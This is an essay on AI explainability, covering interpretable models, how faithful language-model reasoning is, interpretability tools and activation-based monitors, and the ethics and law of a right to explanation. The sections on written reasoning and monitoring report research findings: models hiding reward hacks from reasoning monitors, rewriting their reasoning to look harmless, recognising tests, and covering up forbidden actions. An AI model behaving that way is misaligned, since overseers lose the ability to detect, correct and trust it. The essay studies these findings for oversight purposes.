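In Rudin's best-known example, she and her colleagues wrote a program that searches for short, accurate lists of rules and ran it on arrest records from Broward County, Florida. The list it produced predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the risk score in the Wisconsin case. COMPAS has a 137-item questionnaire,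 and its formula is a trade secret. A defendant can check the list against their own record and can object that it counts being a young man as evidence.

Such a list is a faithful explanation because it is the model itself. Rudin's main objection to explanations of black boxes is that they can't be completely faithful. If a simple explanation agreed with the black box in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead. So in practice it must be wrong in some cases. Suppose Ana's bank approximated its network with a short rule that gave the same verdict for 95% of 10,000 applicants. For the other 500, the rule would explain a decision the bank never made. Even where the verdicts agreed, the network might have reached them for different reasons.

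Rudin thinks models that people can read can usually match the accuracy of black boxes when the data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age, blood pressure or missed payments, though many people assume they must be less accurate. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so some of them are likely to be simple. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team found that the best black boxes were only about one percentage point more accurate than models people could read.

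Models that are interpretable by design don't extend easily to photographs, sound or text, because a single pixel, for example, means nothing by itself. Rudin's group built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training pictures, and then displays the matches. A user can see which wings the network compared, but not why it counted them as similar. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

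Premise 2, that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their outputs, often need not hold for decisions about loans, bail and welfare benefits. A bank can test whether a simple points rule predicts defaults as well as its neural network does. If it does and the bank still uses the network, the bank has chosen opacity. One reason companies choose opacity is that they can charge more for a secret formula than for a three-line rule that anyone could copy.

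### What a model writes before it answers

A language model's written reasoning looks much easier to read than its weights. The model produces this text one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next word. It can therefore use the text as scratch paper. For example, when multiplying two long numbers, it can write down the partial products and use them later, in which case the text contains some of the real calculation.

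A model's written reasoning does not necessarily include all the steps that led to its answer. The model runs through all its network's layers to produce each word, so it can complete several steps without writing them down. It also learned to write from people, who often give respectable reasons for what they did for other reasons. And when developers reward a model for correct answers, they are not rewarding it for describing accurately how it found them.

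Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's explanation of its answer can leave out a factor that influenced the answer. They gave models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a similar case with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Asked for a random odd number, the model always gave one. When the researchers added a line of code rewarding even numbers to its instructions, it almost always answered with an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Comparing the two conditions is enough to show that the reward changed the answer. However,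 small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the interface that Anthropic's customers use.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly also applied to the model's reasoning. A model takes a shortcut, or "reward hack", when it earns a good score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

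*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In the first two rows below, 100 is the level at the start of training.

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | 11.2% | 36.4% |

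Anyone monitoring this run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become about a quarter more common. If the signs rose in proportion to the shortcuts, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 0.364 × 126 ≈ 46.

This was a small run that contributed to no released model, and Google analysed it only afterwards. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, which supports the explanation. The mechanism is also easy to understand, since a model can avoid a penalty on incriminating words by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the words, and leaving out the words has no downside for it. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

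The figures also show why developers want to protect written reasoning. At the start of the run, the model mentioned almost nine out of ten of its shortcuts, a rate that most tools for examining a network's insides can't match.

Written reasoning may become less useful in newer models even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that, according to OpenAI, misbehaviour is harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The OpenAI finding is more direct evidence, because the Anthropic finding concerns what a model can do without writing and does not prove that the model leaves out more when it does write.

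One possible cause is a change in design. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch article, Astra was to use "recurrent depth". A model with this design runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can calculate for longer without producing text. It is unclear whether this explains OpenAI's result.

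Some models can also alter their reasoning text on demand. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability did not exist yet. Such a model could presumably produce harmless-looking reasoning for a harmful action.

In principle, anyone who can read can use an AI system's written reasoning. But companies often show customers only a summary, so the full text is mainly useful to developers, who also run automatic monitors on it.

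### Features and circuits

The third place to look is the network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group of researchers from companies and universities, reviews the work on this approach. The usual method is to split the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test whether that account is correct.

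On the standard view, neurons are hard to interpret individually because of superposition, in which each concept corresponds to a particular combination of neurons. For example, a network with only two neurons that must represent three concepts can't give each concept its own neuron.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rabbit | 1 | 0 |
| Loan | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Russian | −0.5 | −0.87 |

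Neuron 1 changes for all three concepts, so it looks meaningless alone. The two numbers together identify the concept, as long as only one is present. If a text contains all three, such as one about a loan to a Russian rabbit breeder, the rows add up to zero and the information is lost. The arrangement works because most concepts are absent from most texts.

To recover the concepts, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few fixed patterns,

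h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is a pattern, such as a row of the table, and almost all the strengths a are zero for any given input. People then read the texts in which one pattern is strong and give it a label, such as "rabbit". A pattern of this kind is called a feature, and a circuit is a set of features that influence one another and the output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a circuit to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted a calculation tool without saying so. A user gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use the tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491. The circuit showed that a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and later outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool. So the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and reported that answer.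 The reply alone could not have shown this, because a model that checked the tool's result and corrected it would have written the same number.

Circuits are less faithful than this example suggests. The sum of patterns only approximates the activations, and Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that the error will go away. Each label is a guess based on examples. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it did, other parts may compensate, so a part that mattered can look as if it did nothing. The results are also for specialists who have access to the model's weights. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of the company's earlier tools that "they don't speak for themselves".

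### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026 to get round this problem. A language model describes another model's activations in ordinary English, and the description is tested by whether a language model can rebuild the activations from it.

The model under study first reads a text. At one word, the researchers copy the list of activations from one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network. They pass the list to the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the same model. They prompt it to describe an unknown list of numbers, with the list inserted in place of one word in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs about what the numbers represent.

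A second program, the reconstructor, receives only this description and turns it back into a list of numbers. It began as a copy of the same model's earlier layers. The closer its list is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The training program also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error, then repeats the procedure with other activations. The verbalizer has no correct descriptions to imitate at this stage, because nobody has any.

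At first the verbalizer could make nothing of activations and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a round of ordinary training, in which both programs practised on summaries that another Claude model had written of the original texts. They measure success as

share of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average)

where both errors are average squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The initial practice brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the full training to between 0.6 and 0.8.

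### Why an accurate reconstruction can come with a false description

The reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can use the description, so the two programs could develop a private code in which, for example, a sentence about chess meant that the user was angry. In some early runs without the initial practice, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To look for a hidden code in the later versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

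False details are a more common problem. The verbalizer's description of one text about Korean history included a chronicle that the text did not mention. A false detail like this may do little harm to the reconstruction or even improve it, because it points the reconstructor toward old Korean records, and the activations are probably similar for any text on that subject. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify a particular falsehood. The verbalizer made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce that rate.

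People can check the verbalizer's claims about the text by reading the text, but they can't check this way whether the model has recognised a test, which is the kind of claim they most want to rely on. Since the verbalizer is itself a language model, it may guess what a model would usually be doing in such a situation and describe that.

The part of the activations that the reconstruction misses could matter too. A share of 0.7 leaves out 30% of the variance, and the signal that determines whether the model refuses or obeys a request could be a tiny fraction of the whole. Even a true description might concern something the model represented but did not use.

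Researchers tested that last doubt directly by editing the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot, the descriptions at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The edit worked only about half the time, making the second line end in "mouse" or "house", and it sometimes produced odd lines. In the test with odd and even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model give odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not contain the answer it produced.

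### What the descriptions have helped people find

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the message's only obvious clue, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They guessed that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and then found such examples in the training data.

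Another use is to find out whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each of many test conversations and counted a conversation if any description referred to a test. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test in its own text. In real programming conversations the rate was 4% (two of 50), and both conversations were about designing tests.

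These percentages are hard to interpret, because a conversation counted if just one of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test once in a thousand descriptions, about 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of conversations would be counted by mistake. The comparisons are more convincing, since the rate generally fell when the researchers made test questions more realistic and rose when they added a pattern associated with being tested to the activations. On one test, which gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method revealed suspicion of a test less often than the model's written reasoning did.

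The descriptions are also too long for anyone to read in full. Each word-piece in a conversation gets a description of about 500 word-pieces, so a conversation of 10,000 would produce five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard roughly 10,000 word-pieces as the practical limit for a single conversation. They have released their code and several trained verbalizers for models whose weights are public, but only Anthropic can use the method on Claude.

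Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, an improved "lens" that reads concepts from a layer with a single fixed multiplication. It is far less able than a language model to produce a made-up explanation, but it returns only words, and the user has to work out how they fit together.

### Disagreement about what researchers can achieve

By late 2025 Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Its members wrote that they were disappointed by the progress, including their own, and that their methods struggled with models that work through many steps and use tools. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and later thought they had improved the error figures without learning enough about whether the method was useful. For instance, they had expected detectors built from readable features to work better on unfamiliar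 data, but the detectors mostly did not.

The team now prefers to choose a practical problem and try the simplest method first, following the example of an investigation at Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers intend, had dropped to 0%, but the model was recognising the tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found this pattern by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than any pattern found with sparse autoencoders.

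This supports the idea that control can work with much less than a full explanation. But the researchers already suspected what was wrong, and a method that starts with a known problem is less likely to find one that nobody has thought of. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging such research by practical results will push out attempts to understand models at all, because methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model will often get better results. It also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a verbalizer's description. That is true, but the Russian replies show that a description can still be useful if people check it.

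The podcast host Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with DeepMind's Neel Nanda, writes that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks the opposite. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was largely a misreading and that people can study neurons directly. He now rejects evidence that he helped produce in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found what looked like a car concept spread across unrelated dog neurons in an image network. He says he never saw a second example.

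After he retrained that network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many neurons appear to mix jobs because a single job grew in small steps. One neuron responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

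If this holds up, the claim that most neurons mix unrelated ideas, which Amodei repeats in his essay, is wrong or at least out of date. Cammarata calls the finding a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, so the results depend heavily on the tools and standards used.

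Understanding individual neurons would still leave people far from understanding a decision. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, and looking at each one for a minute would take a person about 14 years of full-time work. If the bank's developer learned that neuron 57 responds to recently opened accounts, she would know what one number in Ana's file meant, but she would still have to work out how it combined with hundreds of others to produce 0.13. Cammarata offers a better starting point, since nobody would first have to untangle the network with a second model.

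Anthropic moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the company's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, would concentrate on safety work likely to produce results within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include the decline of written reasoning and the need to find out why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by turning activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

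Amodei's 2027 target was for tools that reliably detect most problems in a model. A company could meet it without fully explaining any network, so the change of priorities does not mean abandoning the target. The change may even help, since monitors are closer to the target than circuit diagrams are. But with about a year left, Anthropic's team does not trust its monitors to work alone, and nobody has a complete list of problems against which to check whether tools detect most of them.

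### When one AI explains another

The verbalizer is as opaque as the model it describes, so it is just as hard to find out why it wrote "this is a safety test." A second verbalizer trained to describe the first would also be opaque.

Anthropic's experiments already use several layers of AI models to interpret another model. In one experiment, researchers had trained a small Claude model to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. A verbalizer described the model's activations in words, a second Claude model read the descriptions and wrote a report, and a third graded the report. Investigators could identify the hidden motive without seeing the training data when they used the verbalizer, but not reliably when they used sparse autoencoders. People graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the grading model, which then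 graded the rest.

Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases independently, only 1% of cases get past both, but if they are copies of one model and miss the same cases, 10% still do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that a verbalizer will describe a deceptive model accurately even if the model itself would not, because the verbalizer is rewarded for including whatever is in the activations. This is plausible, but they have no way to confirm it for a deception that nobody planted.

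The regress can end when people no longer need to trust the explainer. In the case of the Russian replies, researchers found training examples that anyone at Anthropic could read. From these, people understood why the model had switched languages, regardless of whether the verbalizer had described the activations correctly or made a lucky guess. Researchers have gone further in chess, teaching grandmasters ideas extracted from a program and then testing whether the players could use them.

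When a monitor scans millions of conversations, people can measure how often it catches planted problems and how often it raises false alarms, then use those rates to decide when to stop a system. This gives them a behavioural understanding of the monitor, like a doctor's understanding of a blood test whose chemistry she never studied. It can improve control over the system, provided that real problems resemble the planted ones. But if the monitor stops a conversation and engineers cannot check its explanation, they still do not know why the monitor stopped it or why the monitored system behaved as it did.

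## What explanation people are owed, and whether humans meet the same standard

Engineers can judge a monitor by its error rates over millions of conversations, but a person whose application an AI system has turned down has only that one decision to judge it by. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a statistical model for identifying teachers who performed badly, to improve its schools, and used the results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its maker kept it secret. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

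In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) compares this case to Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. and the state executes him a year later without ever telling him the charge. She argues that Bax's colleagues and Josef K. both lacked informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to those in charge and to pursue them under the rules.

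### What an explanation is for

People advocate for themselves in three ways. They help shape rules, for instance by commenting on a draft regulation. They plan under existing rules, for instance by paying off a debt before applying for a mortgage. And they get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of this, so his fate seems both arbitrary and inevitable.

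Vredenburgh thinks a right is justified only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, nothing else would protect that interest better, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. She finds the interest in explanation weighty enough only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and much of the credit system, so people are not owed an explanation for a film recommendation.

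She asks for two kinds of explanation. To shape rules or contest decisions, people need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcome the rule rewards, such as which habits make borrowers more likely to repay. Neither explanation has to describe how the institution reached a particular decision.

Knowing the bare facts of a decision is often not enough to contest it. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with a "red" score would not have known that they had anything to complain about. Similarly, someone who hears that she was denied a job because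 of her credit score can hardly object until she learns that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which it probably isn't.

Sometimes people need to know only the general rule. The Australian government used a program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The program would count A$1,000 as her income in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 without work, and demand money back. Anyone with seasonal work who knows the method can spot this mistake without seeing how the program handled her file.

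Cost is harder to deal with, because an explanation has to be true and easy to follow, and tailoring one to every person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh would let institutions explain a complex algorithm through a simpler set of rules that approximates it. She would also give people free access to experts, who could help them use the explanation and notice patterns across many cases. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which signature was missing.

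The proposal's use of experts is stronger than its use of approximations. Rudin objects that such approximations are sometimes wrong, and the people they are wrong about may have the best grounds for complaint. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to an explanation rules out opaque procedures altogether in some high-stakes cases, where an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to.

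In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh's own conditions give one reason to take this seriously, because regular audits or a generous appeals procedure might correct more mistakes for less money. She replies that appeals achieve little if people cannot tell whether they should appeal. That is convincing for individual mistakes, but much less so for bias, which auditors can find in the statistics and a single applicant usually can't.

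### Three explanations of one refusal

A bank refused Ana a loan because its neural network put her risk of default at 0.13, above the limit of 0.10. She could receive any of three quite different letters.

The first letter contains the full mechanism: Ana's 300 inputs, the network's 100,200 weights and every activation. Ana can check the inputs for errors, such as a debt she has already repaid, and an expert can confirm that the numbers give 0.13. But the letter does not tell Ana what to change or whether the bank treated her fairly.

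The second letter says that the bank would have approved the loan had her income been €44,000 instead of €38,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the result to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. To find one, a program looks for an imaginary applicant x′ whom the network f would accept, so that f(x′) ≤ 0.10, and who is as close as possible to the real applicant x. It can measure the distance as

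d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ

where xₖ is the value of input k and sₖ is how much that input typically varies between applicants. Dividing by sₖ makes euros and months comparable. If incomes typically vary by €12,000, the extra €6,000 is a distance of 0.5.

Suppose the network would also have accepted Ana if her bank account had been 18 months older, and that account ages typically vary by 36 months. Dividing 18 by 36 gives a distance of 0.5 again. Both explanations are true, but they aren't equally useful to Ana, because she can look for a better-paid job but can only wait for her account to age. The bank chooses which explanation to send. If a different postcode would also have got her accepted, the bank has an obvious motive not to mention it.

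A counterfactual is faithful to the network, because the program finds it by running the network. But it holds everything else fixed. Suppose Ana finds a job that pays €44,000 and applies again a year later. She is new to her job and has moved house, and the network gives her 0.12. The letter was correct about last year's application, but she understandably read it as a promise. Under the bank's old points rule she could have relied on such a letter, because every extra €1,000 of income was always worth one point. Advice about what generally helps people repay, which Vredenburgh prefers for planning, would remain useful at another bank, though no network is certain to give her a better score for following it.

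The third letter gives reasons meant to justify the refusal. The bank lends only if it expects at most one in ten similar borrowers to default, because above that level its losses exceed the interest it earns. It counts missed payments against applicants because people who have missed one default more often, and Ana missed one in March. She can reply that she was in hospital that month, and she can argue that the bank's limit is too strict.

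But the network gave 0.11 even with the missed payment deleted, so the bank would still have refused Ana. The third letter gives a sensible reason for worrying about missed payments, but Ana could refute it and still not get the loan. To write an honest letter of this kind, the bank needs either a rule it can read or a person who makes the decision.

| What Ana receives | Correcting a mistake | Getting a loan next time | Disputing the decision |
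| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full mechanism | She can check the inputs, and an expert can check the arithmetic | An expert could try out changes for her | An expert could test for bias |
| Counterfactual | Helps only if it happens to involve the wrong input | A target, without a guarantee | Possible if the change itself is objectionable, such as a different postcode |
| Justifying reasons | She can show that a stated fact is false | She learns what the bank cares about, but perhaps not how much is enough | She can argue that a reason is bad or does not fit her case |

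American credit law requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. A lender can comply with a short phrase such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which names a factor without specifying what income would be enough or justifying the decision.

### Whether human decision-makers do any better

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

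Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use psychological evidence of this kind to argue against strict demands that AI explain its decisions. A loan officer may decide in a few seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then sincerely cite her income as the reason. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. Neither can report how the brain weighed the factors. Yet in 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard and fear it will keep good systems out of the courts and hospitals that have most to gain from them.

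They do support a right to explanation, but they reject the idea that a good explanation must describe a system's inner workings. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims. For example, Mary stays at home on Saturday because she wants to save for a house, and a record of her neurons would only obscure this. For AI, they suggest similar explanations, such as a list of the factors that raised or lowered a driver's insurance premium, or a statement that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night.

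People may also overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) reports that, according to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people make tougher demands on algorithms because they mistakenly believe human decisions are easy to understand. This would fit with people's overconfidence about how well they understand zippers and bicycles.

The psychology is solid enough to show that people cannot simply look up the causes of their decisions. This matters less for reasons that are meant to justify a decision. Suppose a loan officer refuses Ana because he dislikes her shoes, but writes that her debts are too high. He has misreported the cause, but she can still show that her debts are modest, and his manager can overturn the refusal. The stated reason protects her even if it is insincere, though not against an officer who always finds a respectable reason to refuse women. Comparing many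 of his decisions can expose this bias. Such bias is easier to detect in a neural network, because the bank can rerun 10,000 applications with only the applicant's sex changed.

Zerilli and colleagues think the required standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or an AI decides. But they think that if AI could become far more accurate and less biased than people, regulators would probably be right to hold it to a stricter standard. They are unconvinced by the objection that one algorithm can make decisions affecting millions of people, because a supreme court does too.

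But errors matter more when many institutions use the same system. Suppose loan officers at five banks each wrongly refuse 30% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the five banks use one network with the same error rate, the chance is 30%. By the standard Zerilli and colleagues propose, such a network would need a better explanation than any single officer.

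### Two defences of a stricter standard

Some philosophers accept that people are opaque but still want to demand more of machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, start from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability system received a false reading from a faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. An explanation from the intentional stance is that the system "believed" the nose was too high. This explanation is true but useless to an investigator, who needs to know that the designers had let the system rely on a single sensor.

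Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations of machines should sometimes cover their design. Nobody can give such an explanation of most human decisions, because the brain is too poorly understood. People also choose an algorithm's design and can change it much more easily than they can rewire a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what the algorithm does.

This is right about Boeing, but programmers had written that system's rules. Regulators can reasonably demand an account of a neural network's sensors, data and tests. But demanding the explanation that would matter most to Ana won't produce it, because her bank doesn't have it either.

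Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about networks that have no humanly intelligible reasons to report. They imagine one that detects dogs in pictures by using a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x stands for the colour of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this number. A program could translate it into something like "the picture contains a tail", but nobody could check whether that was what the network had used. So, they argue, Zerilli and colleagues cannot assume that an explanation of the human kind is always available.

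The objection is a good one, but it doesn't really support a double standard. If a bank's officers must give a reason that an applicant can understand, and a neural network can't, the network fails a test that the officers pass. The bank could therefore rule out the network without holding it to a stricter standard.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the comparison overlooks what people do after giving a reason. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most participants did not notice and explained a choice they had never made, which seems to be further evidence that people don't know their own reasons. But when they later chose between the same two faces again,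 they kept picking the one they had defended. A similar trick with political statements changed people's opinions for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for the new opinions.

Peters concludes that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it. If a recruiter tells a candidate that she rejected him for lack of experience, then hires someone with no more experience, people will call her inconsistent. She therefore has a motive to act on that reason from then on, even if it was not her real reason the first time. A program that explains a black box's decisions does not influence the black box in this way. If the program gives a prisoner's age as the reason the network predicted he would reoffend, when the network actually used his ethnicity, the program will keep making that mistake until a programmer notices.

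This is a difference between people and present systems, but it mostly helps later applicants. The first candidate still has a false account of his rejection. The experiments also concerned faces and opinions, while a loan officer who makes thirty decisions a day may not remember what he wrote last month. Peters argues that since people are rarely accused of inconsistency, they must usually act consistently with the reasons they state. In a bank, such accusations could be rare because no applicant sees anyone else's letter.

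A bank can also make promises about how its network will decide. If it announces that missed payments stop counting after two years, its developers can add an older missed payment to 10,000 files and check that no decision changes, which is a test no loan officer could take. Peters is right that the network would be redundant if a set of reasons fully determined its output, but a few firm promises would not make it redundant. Language models are a little more like his recruiter, because a reason they have written becomes part of the input for the rest of the conversation. However, they lose that reason if the next applicant's file starts a new conversation.

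### Explaining the decision instead of the device

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks a decision that can harm someone needs explaining, whoever or whatever makes it, and that it is a mistake to ask how explainable an AI should be. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be odd to require that children be "explicable" in everything they do.

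A bank's fraud detector can therefore remain opaque if it only blocks a card until the customer confirms the payment. Robbins also defends a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster. He says it cannot cause harm, because a missed case would be no worse than having no program. That is too optimistic, since an operator who trusts the program may stop listening for the signs herself. The program's speed and accuracy are still a strong argument for using it.

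Refusing a loan does need a justification, so Robbins would not let an opaque network do it. An explanation from the network would be useful, he argues, only if someone could tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable. But if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

Robbins's catch is less damaging than it looks, because a bank may know that it should consider income, debts and missed payments and ignore religion, but not know how much a missed payment should count. Machine learning can estimate this from repayment records and produce a points rule that anyone can read. Robbins's argument is much stronger against a network with 300 inputs, most of which nobody has defended as reasons for refusing a loan.

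He also thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person who uses the system, since an applicant cannot judge whether her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The loan officer probably can, but he doesn't know that Ana was in hospital in March, and she won't know to tell him unless she learns that the missed payment affected the decision.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) combines Robbins's idea with a role for opaque AI. In one example, a health insurer's system pays out the claims it scores highly. An employee examines every other claim without help from the AI, so whenever the insurer rejects a claim, a person can say why. In another example, a hospital's AI suggests which tests would help to find out whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors base the diagnosis on the results.

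Ana's bank could do the same by letting the network approve loans but never refuse them. Her application would then go to an officer who has reasons for his decision and can hear about the hospital. This seems the best arrangement for a bank that wants to keep its network, but it isn't neutral. If the network rarely approves people from her district, most of them face a slower and perhaps stricter procedure, and the officer may guess why their files are on his desk. The arrangement also works badly when applicants compete for a limited number of places. Once a network has filled nine of ten jobs, the other applicants have lost most of their chances before any person has looked at their applications.

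### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example if the person has consented. Even then, the person can state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that it was therefore controversial whether the GDPR contained such a right.

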